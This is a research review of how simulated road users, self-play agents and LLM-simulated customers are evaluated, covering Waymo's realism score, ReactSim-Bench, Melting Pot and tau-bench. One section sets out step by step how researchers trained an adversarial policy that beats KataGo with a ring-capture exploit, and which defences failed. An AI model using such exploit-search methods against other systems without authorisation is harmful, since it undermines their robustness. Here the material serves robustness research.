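Waymo launched its Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023, when researchers had no common way to measure how realistic simulated road users were. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes two flawed extremes. In log replay, the other drivers never give way, so they seem far more aggressive than real ones, while drivers that follow simple rules give way too readily. The challenge was meant to encourage models between these extremes that would match the full range of human behaviour.

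Each test starts with a map and about one second of recorded movement. The entrant's model then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, moving up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in steps of a tenth of a second. The 44,920 test scenes all come from Waymo's recordings of real streets.

Comparing each simulated path directly with the recorded one would be unfair, because a driver approaching a yellow light may reasonably stop or carry on. Counting collisions is not enough either, since a simulation in which nobody moves has none. The score instead measures how likely the recorded continuation was, judging by the 32 simulated ones. For a feature such as speed, the calculation has three steps:

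1. For each road user, a program sorts the speeds from the 32 simulations into a histogram.
2. It finds the band of the histogram that contains the recorded speed. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that band, the likelihood is 0.25.
3. It does the same for the other features and takes a weighted average.

Over N scenes, the result is

realism score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Lᵢⱼ

where Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of feature j in scene i, and the weights wⱼ add up to one. Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes three groups of features in the current version:

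- Kinematic features are speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- Interactive features are whether a road user collides with something, the distance to the nearest object, and the time left before a collision at current speeds.
- Map features are whether a road user leaves the road, the distance to the road's edge, and whether a vehicle runs a red light.

Cornelisse writes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and leaving the road each count for 25% of the score, while the four kinematic features together count for 20%.

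Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but it invites researchers to keep submitting models to the leaderboards (Waymo, *Challenges*). *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists two of the leading models, SMART-R1 at 0.7855 and TrajTok at 0.7852. Scores have barely moved for more than a year. A model called CATK had already reached 0.785 by the end of April 2025, according to a table in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

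These scores are closer to the maximum than they look. Cornelisse took a set of recordings without collisions or off-road driving and submitted each recorded path 32 times as if it were a simulation. This method, called log replay, is the one these models are supposed to replace. It scored 0.820, the highest result possible on those scenes, while random driving scored 0.454. Entrants cannot copy the recordings because Waymo keeps the continuations of the test scenes secret.

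### What the score can miss

The score is an average over mostly ordinary driving. A simulator that scored zero on one scene in every 1,000 would lose less than 0.001, and learning to handle those scenes perfectly would raise its score by even less. A model near the top of the leaderboard could therefore get rare interactions completely wrong.

Each scene also has only one recorded future, which makes rare behaviour hard to reward. Suppose that 1% of drivers run a certain red light, and that each scene contains one driver. If simulated drivers also run the light 1% of the time, the recorded outcome has a likelihood of 0.99 in 99 scenes out of 100 and 0.01 in the other, for an average of 0.9802. If simulated drivers never run the light, the 99 scenes each have a likelihood of 1 and the other has a likelihood of almost zero, for an average of about 0.99, so the less realistic simulator scores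 higher. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods, which is the measure Montali and colleagues set out to approximate, would give the realistic simulator the higher score. But according to Cornelisse, the program converts the logarithms back into likelihoods before averaging them.

Timing has little effect on the score because, as Cornelisse found, the scoring code pools all the moments of a simulation into one histogram for each road user. A driver who closes a gap and then reopens it can produce much the same speeds and distances as one who opens it and then closes it. The code also doesn't count how often a vehicle collides within a simulation. When Cornelisse added a collision at every moment of one simulation out of 32, the score hardly changed, but one brief collision in each of the 32 reduced it from 0.82 to 0.57.

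The challenge's eight-second simulations are short for an interaction, and they leave out road users who enter the scene after the start. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) extended the simulations to 60 seconds and compared SUMO, a rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, with SMART, a learned model with about 8 million. SMART had scored 0.751 on the 2024 version of the challenge and SUMO 0.653. Over 60 seconds, their collision rates were similar, at 0.35% for SMART and 0.47% for SUMO, but SMART's vehicles left the road nearly three times as often as SUMO's. At one large junction, about 50 seconds into the simulation, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic and several vehicles crashed.

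Most importantly, Waymo's challenge does not test how the other simulated road users would respond to a different driver. Waymo requires entrants to simulate the car under test too, and scores it by how well it imitates the recording. Entrants must model that car separately from the other road users so that a new version of the driving software could in principle replace it, but Waymo never makes that swap in the challenge.

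### When the recording is misleading

A model can also lose points for driving better than the recording. In one scene that Wang and colleagues examined, sensor noise made a real car appear to hit the edge of the road. Their original model left the road in 6.7% of cases and scored 0.700. After further training to avoid collisions, it left the road in 0.5% of cases, but its score fell to 0.550. The researchers reviewed the validation scenes by hand and estimated that about 6% had this kind of problem.

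Cornelisse found similar errors in 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes. About 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Almost all the collisions were probably labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver who followed every recorded path exactly but never collided or left the road. This driver got 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

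Waymo has since improved its collision check by treating vehicles as capsules instead of boxes, which are closer to their real shape. This should remove some false collisions between vehicles, but it will not help when the map is wrong, for example when it omits the entrance to a car park.

Recordings can also leave out the reason for a driver's action. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that slowed down, probably for something the recording vehicle could not see. CATK copied the slowdown and stopped its simulated car in the middle of the road with no vehicle ahead. In the researchers' corrected version, the car kept driving. CATK's version scored 0.6120 and the corrected version scored 0.5103.

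The correction reduced the share of test scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but also lowered the realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. Part of that drop may reflect less realistic driving, since the corrected vehicles kept slightly different distances from each other than real vehicles do. The score also penalizes vehicles for not copying unexplained stops, so it cannot show by itself how much of the drop came from each.

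### ReactSim-Bench

To find out how simulated drivers respond to a car that departs from the recording, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, took control of the car away from the simulator. They built 2,636 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving, in four steps:

1. They selected recorded scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to the car for an interaction.
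2. They ran a driving program, Diffusion Planner, 16 times in each scene. They removed its route instructions and increased its randomness so that it would produce varied paths.
3. They automatically discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible, involved too little interaction, or drove into a stationary or slow vehicle.
4. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene. The conflict had to be one that the other drivers could reasonably avoid.

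In 937 of the scenarios, the car follows roughly its recorded path but at a different speed. In 900 it moves sideways, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it heads in a different direction.

Log replay fails badly in these scenarios because the replayed vehicles do not react to the car. At least one of them collided with it in 83.46% of scenarios, and at least one came within half a second of a collision in 98.14%. These figures show that the other drivers had to react. They do not measure how often log replay fails in ordinary testing, because the researchers had looked for paths that would cause such conflicts.

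Zhang and colleagues then trained six models on about 640,000 nuPlan scenes and tested them twice. In one test, the model controlled every vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge. In the other, the car followed its new path and the model controlled only the other road users. SMART, CATK and TrajTok repeatedly choose the next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model generates text. CTG and VBD start from random noise and gradually refine it into paths. MTR was designed to predict movements, not to simulate traffic.

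The main measure is the number of vehicles per scenario that are at fault in a collision with the car. A vehicle is normally at fault if its front hits the car, but not if it had stopped or the car hit it from behind. The last column shows how closely speeds and turns match the recordings when the model controls every vehicle.

| Simulated drivers | At-fault collisions, model controls every vehicle | At-fault collisions, car follows its own path | Vehicles within half a second of hitting the car, car follows its own path | Kinematic realism |
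|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.983 | 1.538 | – |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 | 0.948 | 0.272 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 | 0.582 | 0.238 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 | 0.398 | 0.351 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.403 | 0.365 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.417 | 0.365 |

All six models reacted to some extent. The best model had about 86% fewer at-fault collisions than log replay. But the three most realistic models had about 0.01 collisions per scenario when they controlled every vehicle and about 0.14 when they did not.

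More realistic models did not reliably react better. MTR had the least realistic movements of the six but almost as few collisions as the best models. CATK was more realistic than SMART but had slightly more collisions, a difference of only about two in the whole test. Near misses matched the realism scores better, since the three most realistic models also had the fewest. Realism therefore helps to separate weak models from strong ones, but is of little use for identifying which strong model reacts best.

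### Why realistic models can react badly

The models learned by imitating recordings, in which other drivers respond to what the car actually did. Once the car does something else in simulation, situations arise that were not in the recordings. The models may then continue as if nothing had changed, and each mistake takes the simulation further from the recorded situations.

In one scenario, the car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, so the vehicle behind has to slow down. CTG's vehicle barely reacted to the change and hit the car. CATK's braked, but not enough. Only TrajTok's slowed down in time.

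A model that controls every vehicle can also make its own predictions come true, an advantage it loses in the second test. If it predicts that the car on the ramp will wait, it can make the car wait and move the other vehicles accordingly. It can also prevent a collision by moving either vehicle.

The rise from 0.01 to 0.14 reflects both this advantage and the greater difficulty of the second test, in which the car follows a path that the researchers chose for its conflicts with other traffic. A fairer comparison would give the car a new but ordinary path, such as one that the next version of a developer's software would take.

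CATK is a version of SMART trained further on its own simulations to recover from its mistakes. This training reduced its collisions when it controlled every vehicle but not when the car followed its own path, which suggests that more of the usual training is not enough. Self-play, in which copies of a driver train against each other, exposes a model to more unusual situations, but the method does not itself make the resulting drivers behave like people.

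The two kinds of test can also favour different designs. A model may plan several moves at once and carry them out before processing the scene again. Zhang and colleagues found that planning more than once a second generally improved reactions, because the model registered the car's movements sooner. In Waymo's challenge, frequent planning tends to lower the score, because small errors build up and there is no independent car to react to. A developer who tuned a simulator for the leaderboard could therefore make it worse at reacting.

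### What real drivers would have done

ReactSim-Bench fixes the car's path in advance, so the other drivers respond to the car but it never responds to them, which is the reverse of log replay. The benchmark tests whether a driver brakes for a car that merges early, but it cannot include the indecisive driver from the lane-change example, whose last move depends on the car giving up and then trying again.

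A larger problem is that the test treats every avoided collision as a success, while real drivers sometimes collide. Suppose that nine out of ten drivers would brake in time for the car on the ramp and the tenth would be looking at a phone. A simulator in which all ten brake would get a perfect score, but it would make a driving system that merges too early look safer than it is. Rule-based drivers that yield too readily might do well on ReactSim-Bench for the same reason, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any.

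Some of the models may also have avoided collisions in ways that people rarely do. Vehicles simulated by SMART and CATK accelerated or braked at more than 6 metres per second squared in about 10% of time steps, compared with 0.16% in the recordings. These figures cover all vehicles at all times, so they do not show how many collisions the models avoided by braking unusually hard.

When a simulated car takes a path that the real car did not, no recording can show what people would have done. Rahmani and colleagues use the term "counterfactual validity under intervention" for the requirement that a simulation stay accurate after someone changes what happened, and they say that earlier surveys of the field did not address it.

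Driving-simulator studies with people could supply some of this evidence. A researcher could have volunteers act as the driver behind the ramp, show them the early merge, and record who brakes and when. Repeating the scene with 100 people would give a range of responses instead of a single recorded one. If the driving software controlled the car live, the car and the volunteer could also respond to each other, which a fixed path rules out.

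A hundred volunteers would be enough to check common responses. If 60 of them let the car in, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, and a simulator in which 95% of drivers let it in would clearly be wrong. Checking rare failures would take far more volunteers. Even if all 100 braked in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 volunteers. People may also drive differently when they know nobody can get hurt.

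Developers could also test a simulator when they update a car's software. Before releasing a new version, a developer could store the simulator's predictions of how other drivers will respond to it, such as how often they will close a gap when the car signals. The developer could then compare those predictions with recordings from real traffic, but only for versions it already considers safe enough to release. Recordings from drones or roadside cameras could help with unexplained stops, because they can show what was happening beyond a single car's view.

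### The ISO standard for simulators

Regulators also need to know whether they can trust a simulator. The International Organization for Standardization has published the first international standard for judging this, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026) reports that the standard sets out how to qualify a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it.

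ISO/PAS 34506 supports two recent sets of United Nations rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. These require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that their test environments are credible and fit for purpose. The standard gives manufacturers and approval authorities a common method for showing this, but it does not replace the regulations' requirements.

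Highways News mentions no minimum accuracy for simulated drivers. The accuracy needed depends on the situation, and a simulator good enough to test braking for a mattress may not be good enough to test an early merge. For the merge, a manufacturer could report results from a test like ReactSim-Bench, but would also need evidence of how often real drivers fail to brake.

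## Tests against unfamiliar opponents and partners

Simulated drivers that learn from recordings have few examples to imitate when something rare happens. Self-play doesn't depend on recordings, because the agent trains with copies or earlier versions of itself as partners and opponents. It can therefore meet situations that no human log contains. But the copies share its habits, so it may do well with them and badly with others. Researchers check for this by testing the agent with partners and opponents it did not meet in training.

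### How self-play produces rare interactions

A self-play driver starts by choosing moves almost at random. Copies of it control every vehicle in a simulated scene, and each copy receives a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The training program makes the moves that led to rewards more likely, gives every vehicle the updated driver and repeats the process. The traffic is chaotic at first and becomes more skilful as the driver improves. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) that this changing traffic includes many dangerous interactions that human recordings almost never contain.

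It also takes little compute. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driver on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Self-play can replace recordings from a new city. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model that had learned from recordings in Boston reached its destination in 42% of scenes in Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. After self-play on a map of Singapore, it succeeded in over 90%, and its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. The researchers used no recordings of Singapore's drivers for training, but they penalised the model for straying too far from its Boston driving.

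### Why copies share blind spots

In plain self-play every counterpart is a copy of the agent, so A replaces C₁ to Cₖ in the earlier formula for the probability of an episode:

P(episode) = S(s) × ∏ₜ [ A(aₜ | hₜ) × A(c₁ₜ | hₜ) × … × A(cₖₜ | hₜ) ]

An interaction therefore becomes rare in training if it requires moves that the agent seldom makes. If an opponent can win only by making ten unusual moves, and the agent would choose each one 1% of the time, that sequence occurs about once in 10²⁰ games. Developers add randomness to make the games more varied, but random moves seldom produce a ten-step plan.

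Errors of judgement can also go unnoticed. If the agent rates a losing position as safe, the copy it is playing against does too, and so has no reason to attack. The game continues, and the agent learns nothing about its mistake.

Drivers also have to share conventions. When two cars meet in a narrow lane, they can pass safely if both move to their left or both move to their right. Self-play drivers who always move left will pass each other safely but crash into drivers who always move right. Rewarding drivers for arriving safely favours neither convention, and Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it does not even rule out driving in reverse.

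### The opponent that beat KataGo

The best-known example of a blind spot comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human at its usual settings, had learned by self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent for the sole purpose of beating it:

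1. They started with an untrained neural network and had it play against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. The opponent learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not see its internal parameters.
4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or let KataGo search further ahead.

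The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, more than enough to beat the best human players. With 10 million search steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The opponent played Go poorly, and amateurs could beat it. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

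KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and people had used it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, neither self-play nor public play had exposed the weakness. Their search found it with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Some self-play games may have contained a similar ring, but too few for KataGo to learn how to defend it. The number of simulated games is therefore weak evidence that they include a particular losing line, even when the simulator follows the rules perfectly and could produce that line.

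A record without losses has the same limitation, because the rule of three would give an upper bound on KataGo's loss rate only against opponents like those it had already faced.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. This worked against the original opponent, which lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further against the improved KataGo, and the opponent won 47% of 400 games.

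Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They then trained a new opponent against each finished defence.

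| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four opponents used variations of the ring attack. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. The researchers also found a different attack, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

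The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, another new opponent won 81% of games at 512 search steps but 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

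KataGo's developers have since released networks based on transformers, which give significantly stronger analysis according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the new design alone will not remove the weakness, but the newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game he avoided fights and kept his early lead, so the match is not evidence about the ring attack.

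### When self-play is hard to exploit

In some games, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again, and may never settle on the safe strategy of playing each a third of the time.

*GARIP* (2026) compares plain self-play with methods that dampen these cycles. The methods helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a game where it did not cycle, the agent trained by plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and newly trained opponents won only 25% of games against that agent. Self-play therefore does not always leave an agent as vulnerable as KataGo.

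Matches between existing agents may not reveal which ones are vulnerable to new opponents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against a newly trained opponent. This result comes from only one training run per agent.

### Melting Pot

Newly trained opponents show how badly an agent can perform, but developers may also want to know how it performs with a range of unfamiliar agents, some of them cooperative. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 tests that measure this.

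Each test puts a developer's agents in a small game world with other agents that the researchers have trained and then frozen. Developers can train their own agents in that world however they like, but not with the frozen agents. In the test, the developer's agents may make up most of the group or only a minority of it. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents.

In one of the worlds, agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better if others do it. A test can add unfamiliar agents that always clean or ones that never do. A group that has learned to share the work may do well on its own but badly with newcomers that only collect apples. Leibo and colleagues found that standard training methods had weaknesses like this that did not show up in their training scores.

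Melting Pot measures how well agents generalise to unfamiliar opponents and partners, but it includes only the kinds its designers thought of. These opponents and partners are trained programs, so a good score does not show that an agent can cope with people. The tests also do not estimate how often an agent would encounter each kind.

### Self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, ran a similar test for driving. They used self-play to train a planner, the software that decides how a car moves, and then placed it among several kinds of simulated drivers. They produced these drivers by training one network with ten adjustable settings that controlled the weight given to goals such as comfort and keeping its distance. One combination of settings produced aggressive drivers that often overtook and changed lanes, and another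 produced cautious drivers that drove slowly and left wide gaps.

The tests used 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's public recordings and the 1,000 that ranked highest for interaction, based on factors such as crossing paths and near misses. A planner scored zero for a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. Otherwise, it scored up to 100, depending on comfort and lane-keeping.

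| Planner and scenes | Self-play traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play planner, interactive scenes | 59.5 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| Self-play planner, random scenes | 64.6 | 58.0 | 52.3 |
| Rule-based planner, interactive scenes | 29.2 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Rule-based planner, random scenes | 67.1 | 55.4 | 47.7 |

On interactive scenes, the self-play planner lost 22% of its score in aggressive traffic and 33% in cautious traffic. On random scenes, it lost 10% and 19%, respectively. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the planner had adapted too closely to the drivers it trained with.

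The scores alone do not prove this, because the rule-based planner had no training partners to adapt to, yet it lost an even larger share of its score in all four comparisons. Aggressive and cautious traffic may be harder for any driving system. Slow drivers, for example, can block the way to the destination.

The collision figures are better evidence. The self-play planner caused the fewest collisions among copies of itself and substantially more in every other kind of traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues also tracked its collisions over 100 billion training steps. With a simple reward, it caused almost no collisions among its copies at any stage. It caused about ten times as many among rule-based drivers, and further training did not steadily reduce them.

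Aggressive and cautious drivers are unfamiliar to the planner but not necessarily realistic. On interactive scenes they scored 0.68 for realism, about the same as rule-based drivers at 0.67 and below the imitation model SMART at 0.74. The results show that the planner's performance depends on how other drivers behave, but they do not predict how often it would crash among human drivers.

### Adding a little human data

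Cornelisse and colleagues tried to make self-play drivers more human by adding a small number of recordings. They first trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new driver by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model:

penalty = λ × Σ H(a) × ln[ H(a) / A(a) ]

Here H(a) is the probability that the imitation model makes move a, A(a) is the probability that the self-play driver makes it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all possible moves, and the training program averages it over the situations the driver meets. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation.

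The test compared the resulting driver with a plain self-play driver and CATK, the version of SMART with extra training on its own simulations, in 10,000 recorded scenes. Each drove one car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

| Driver | Human data used | Realism | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
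| Self-play with human regularisation | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Imitation model (CATK) | 52 days | 0.755 | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The human data made the driver safer and more realistic than plain self-play did. Its at-fault collisions were also milder. In 2% of them, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% for the plain self-play driver. The plain self-play driver rushed and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the driver trained with human data.

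CATK was the most realistic but had the most collisions. It was not at fault in most of them, and some were probably unavoidable because replayed vehicles do not react. It was still at fault in more than twice as many collisions as the regularised driver.

### Choosing simulated counterparts

This trade-off matters when developers use these models as the other drivers in a test. CATK drives most like ordinary people, so it is the more natural choice for estimating how often an event occurs. But its mistakes in unfamiliar situations can cause crashes that real drivers would avoid, and ReactSim-Bench found the same problem when the car under test left its recorded path. A regularised self-play driver handles unexpected situations better, so it may compensate for errors by the agent that a real driver would not have noticed in time, making the agent look safer than it is.

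Developers could run the same test with both kinds of driver. If the agent fails with both, it probably has a fault. If it fails only with CATK, developers need to check whether CATK did something no person would do. Cornelisse and colleagues used each model to drive the car under test, so they did not test the models as surrounding traffic.

The realism score is a poor measure of rare human behaviour, and self-play can also remove such behaviour with almost no regularisation penalty. If the imitation model makes a move half the time and the self-play driver cuts this to 0.5%, the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 2. If the imitation model makes a move once in 1,000 times and the driver makes the same hundredfold cut, the penalty is only about 0.004.

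Thirty minutes of driving is only about 200 scenes of nine seconds each, so it may not include that behaviour. Something that happens in one scene in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample that small. The recordings also follow only the cars that collected the data, whose drivers may be more careful than most. More data did not help much here, as the realism score stayed at about 0.725.

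### Would larger and more varied populations close the gap?

If the problem is that copies behave alike, developers could train each agent with a wider range of partners. One way is to give every copy a different reward, with some rewards favoring speed and others comfort or safety. GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system, did this over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Distelzweig and colleagues describe it as highly effective, although they did not test it themselves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that varies the environment and the other player together.

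Other experiments support training with partners that change. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against attackers that kept learning resisted new attacks better than models trained against fixed attackers. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained drivers only against replayed human traffic. These drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when surrounded by copies of themselves.

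Rowe and colleagues gave their self-play drivers varied rewards, then used a photorealistic simulator to test a planner that had learned from them. It scored 38.5 on average, while a planner of the same design that had learned from human driving scored 35.7. But on the most difficult of four levels, it scored 21.6 and the human-trained planner scored 32.5. Part of that gap may come from its camera input, because it had learned to drive in a world of simple boxes and then had to adapt to realistic images.

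Varied rewards also produce a limited range of drivers, who have different priorities but all pursue them competently. The behaviour of a driver looking at a phone, or of the indecisive driver from the lane-change example, comes more from poor attention or a changing mood than from unusual priorities. A simulator could include such drivers only if someone modelled those lapses or learned them from recordings.

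The KataGo experiments suggest that training opponents have to vary in the right ways. Nine rounds of attack and defence produced nine attackers, but all of them used some form of the ring, and the final defender still lost to a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues recommend maintaining a population of different strategies, which they had not tried.

Developers can freeze an agent after training, whatever population it trained with, and train a new opponent against it, recording how much computation it takes to find a failure. Any legal move is a fair test in Go, but a search for driving failures must also exclude behaviour that no real driver would show. None of these self-play studies measured how often real drivers do what the simulated drivers did.

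## Comparisons of simulated users and real people

When the agent under test is a customer-service chatbot, a language model usually plays the customer. This simulated user is easier to check than a simulated driver, because a researcher can give a person the same instructions, have them talk to the same agent, and compare the conversations. Two studies from early 2026 did this and found that the simulated users were more polite and forthcoming than people, and that agents usually did better with the simulated users.

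### How tau-bench works

Both studies used tau-bench, a 2024 test with 115 tasks for an online shop's help desk and 50 for an airline's. In each task, a language model plays the customer and receives private instructions. In one example, the customer lives in Philadelphia and wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, have any price difference put on a gift card, and learn the amount.

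The agent does not see these instructions, but it has the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records in a database. The agent and the customer exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the one correct final state, so an agent that picks the second-cheapest lamp fails even if the conversation was pleasant. The program also checks that the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

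The agent's success also depends on what the simulated user tells it. If the user never mentions the gift card, the agent may send the refund elsewhere and fail without having made a mistake. A user who volunteers every detail in the first message leaves the agent nothing to ask for.

### People in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer. Three groups each worked through all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, which produced 495 conversations. Participants rated the agent in a survey after each conversation. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

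They combined six comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

- Style covers the length, politeness and variety of the customer's messages.
- Information covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- Outcome is how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty.
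- Rating is how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

Each of the first four is an average over several features. For a feature with value M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity of about 48. The outcome score is 100 minus the average gap in success rates across five difficulty groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. The index is the unweighted average of all six scores.

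| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcome | Rating | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
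| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The study scored people by comparing the three groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. Newer and stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, but its results give little reason to expect that models with greater general ability would close the gap between simulators and people.

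The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, so Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode".

A simulator can also match people's outcomes without matching their behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same outcome score as people, 91.9, but an index of only 60.3. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated twin for each of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus. The twins largely matched people on whether to buy, but only about 2% chose the same product, and the steps they took had little in common with the real shoppers' steps.

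The success rates are based on the database check, which often disagreed with the participants. The participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures had succeeded.

### Politer, longer and less blunt

The table lists some of the largest differences Zhou and colleagues report. UserLM-8B is a smaller model trained to imitate users.

| Feature of the customer's messages | People | Simulator |
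|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| A polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| An expression of certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| A change of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns.

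In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice without explaining. GPT-4o apologised when the agent pointed out a mismatch, then told it to add three bags to that booking. An agent that has practised only with GPT-4o has rarely dealt with a customer who rejects its work without saying why.

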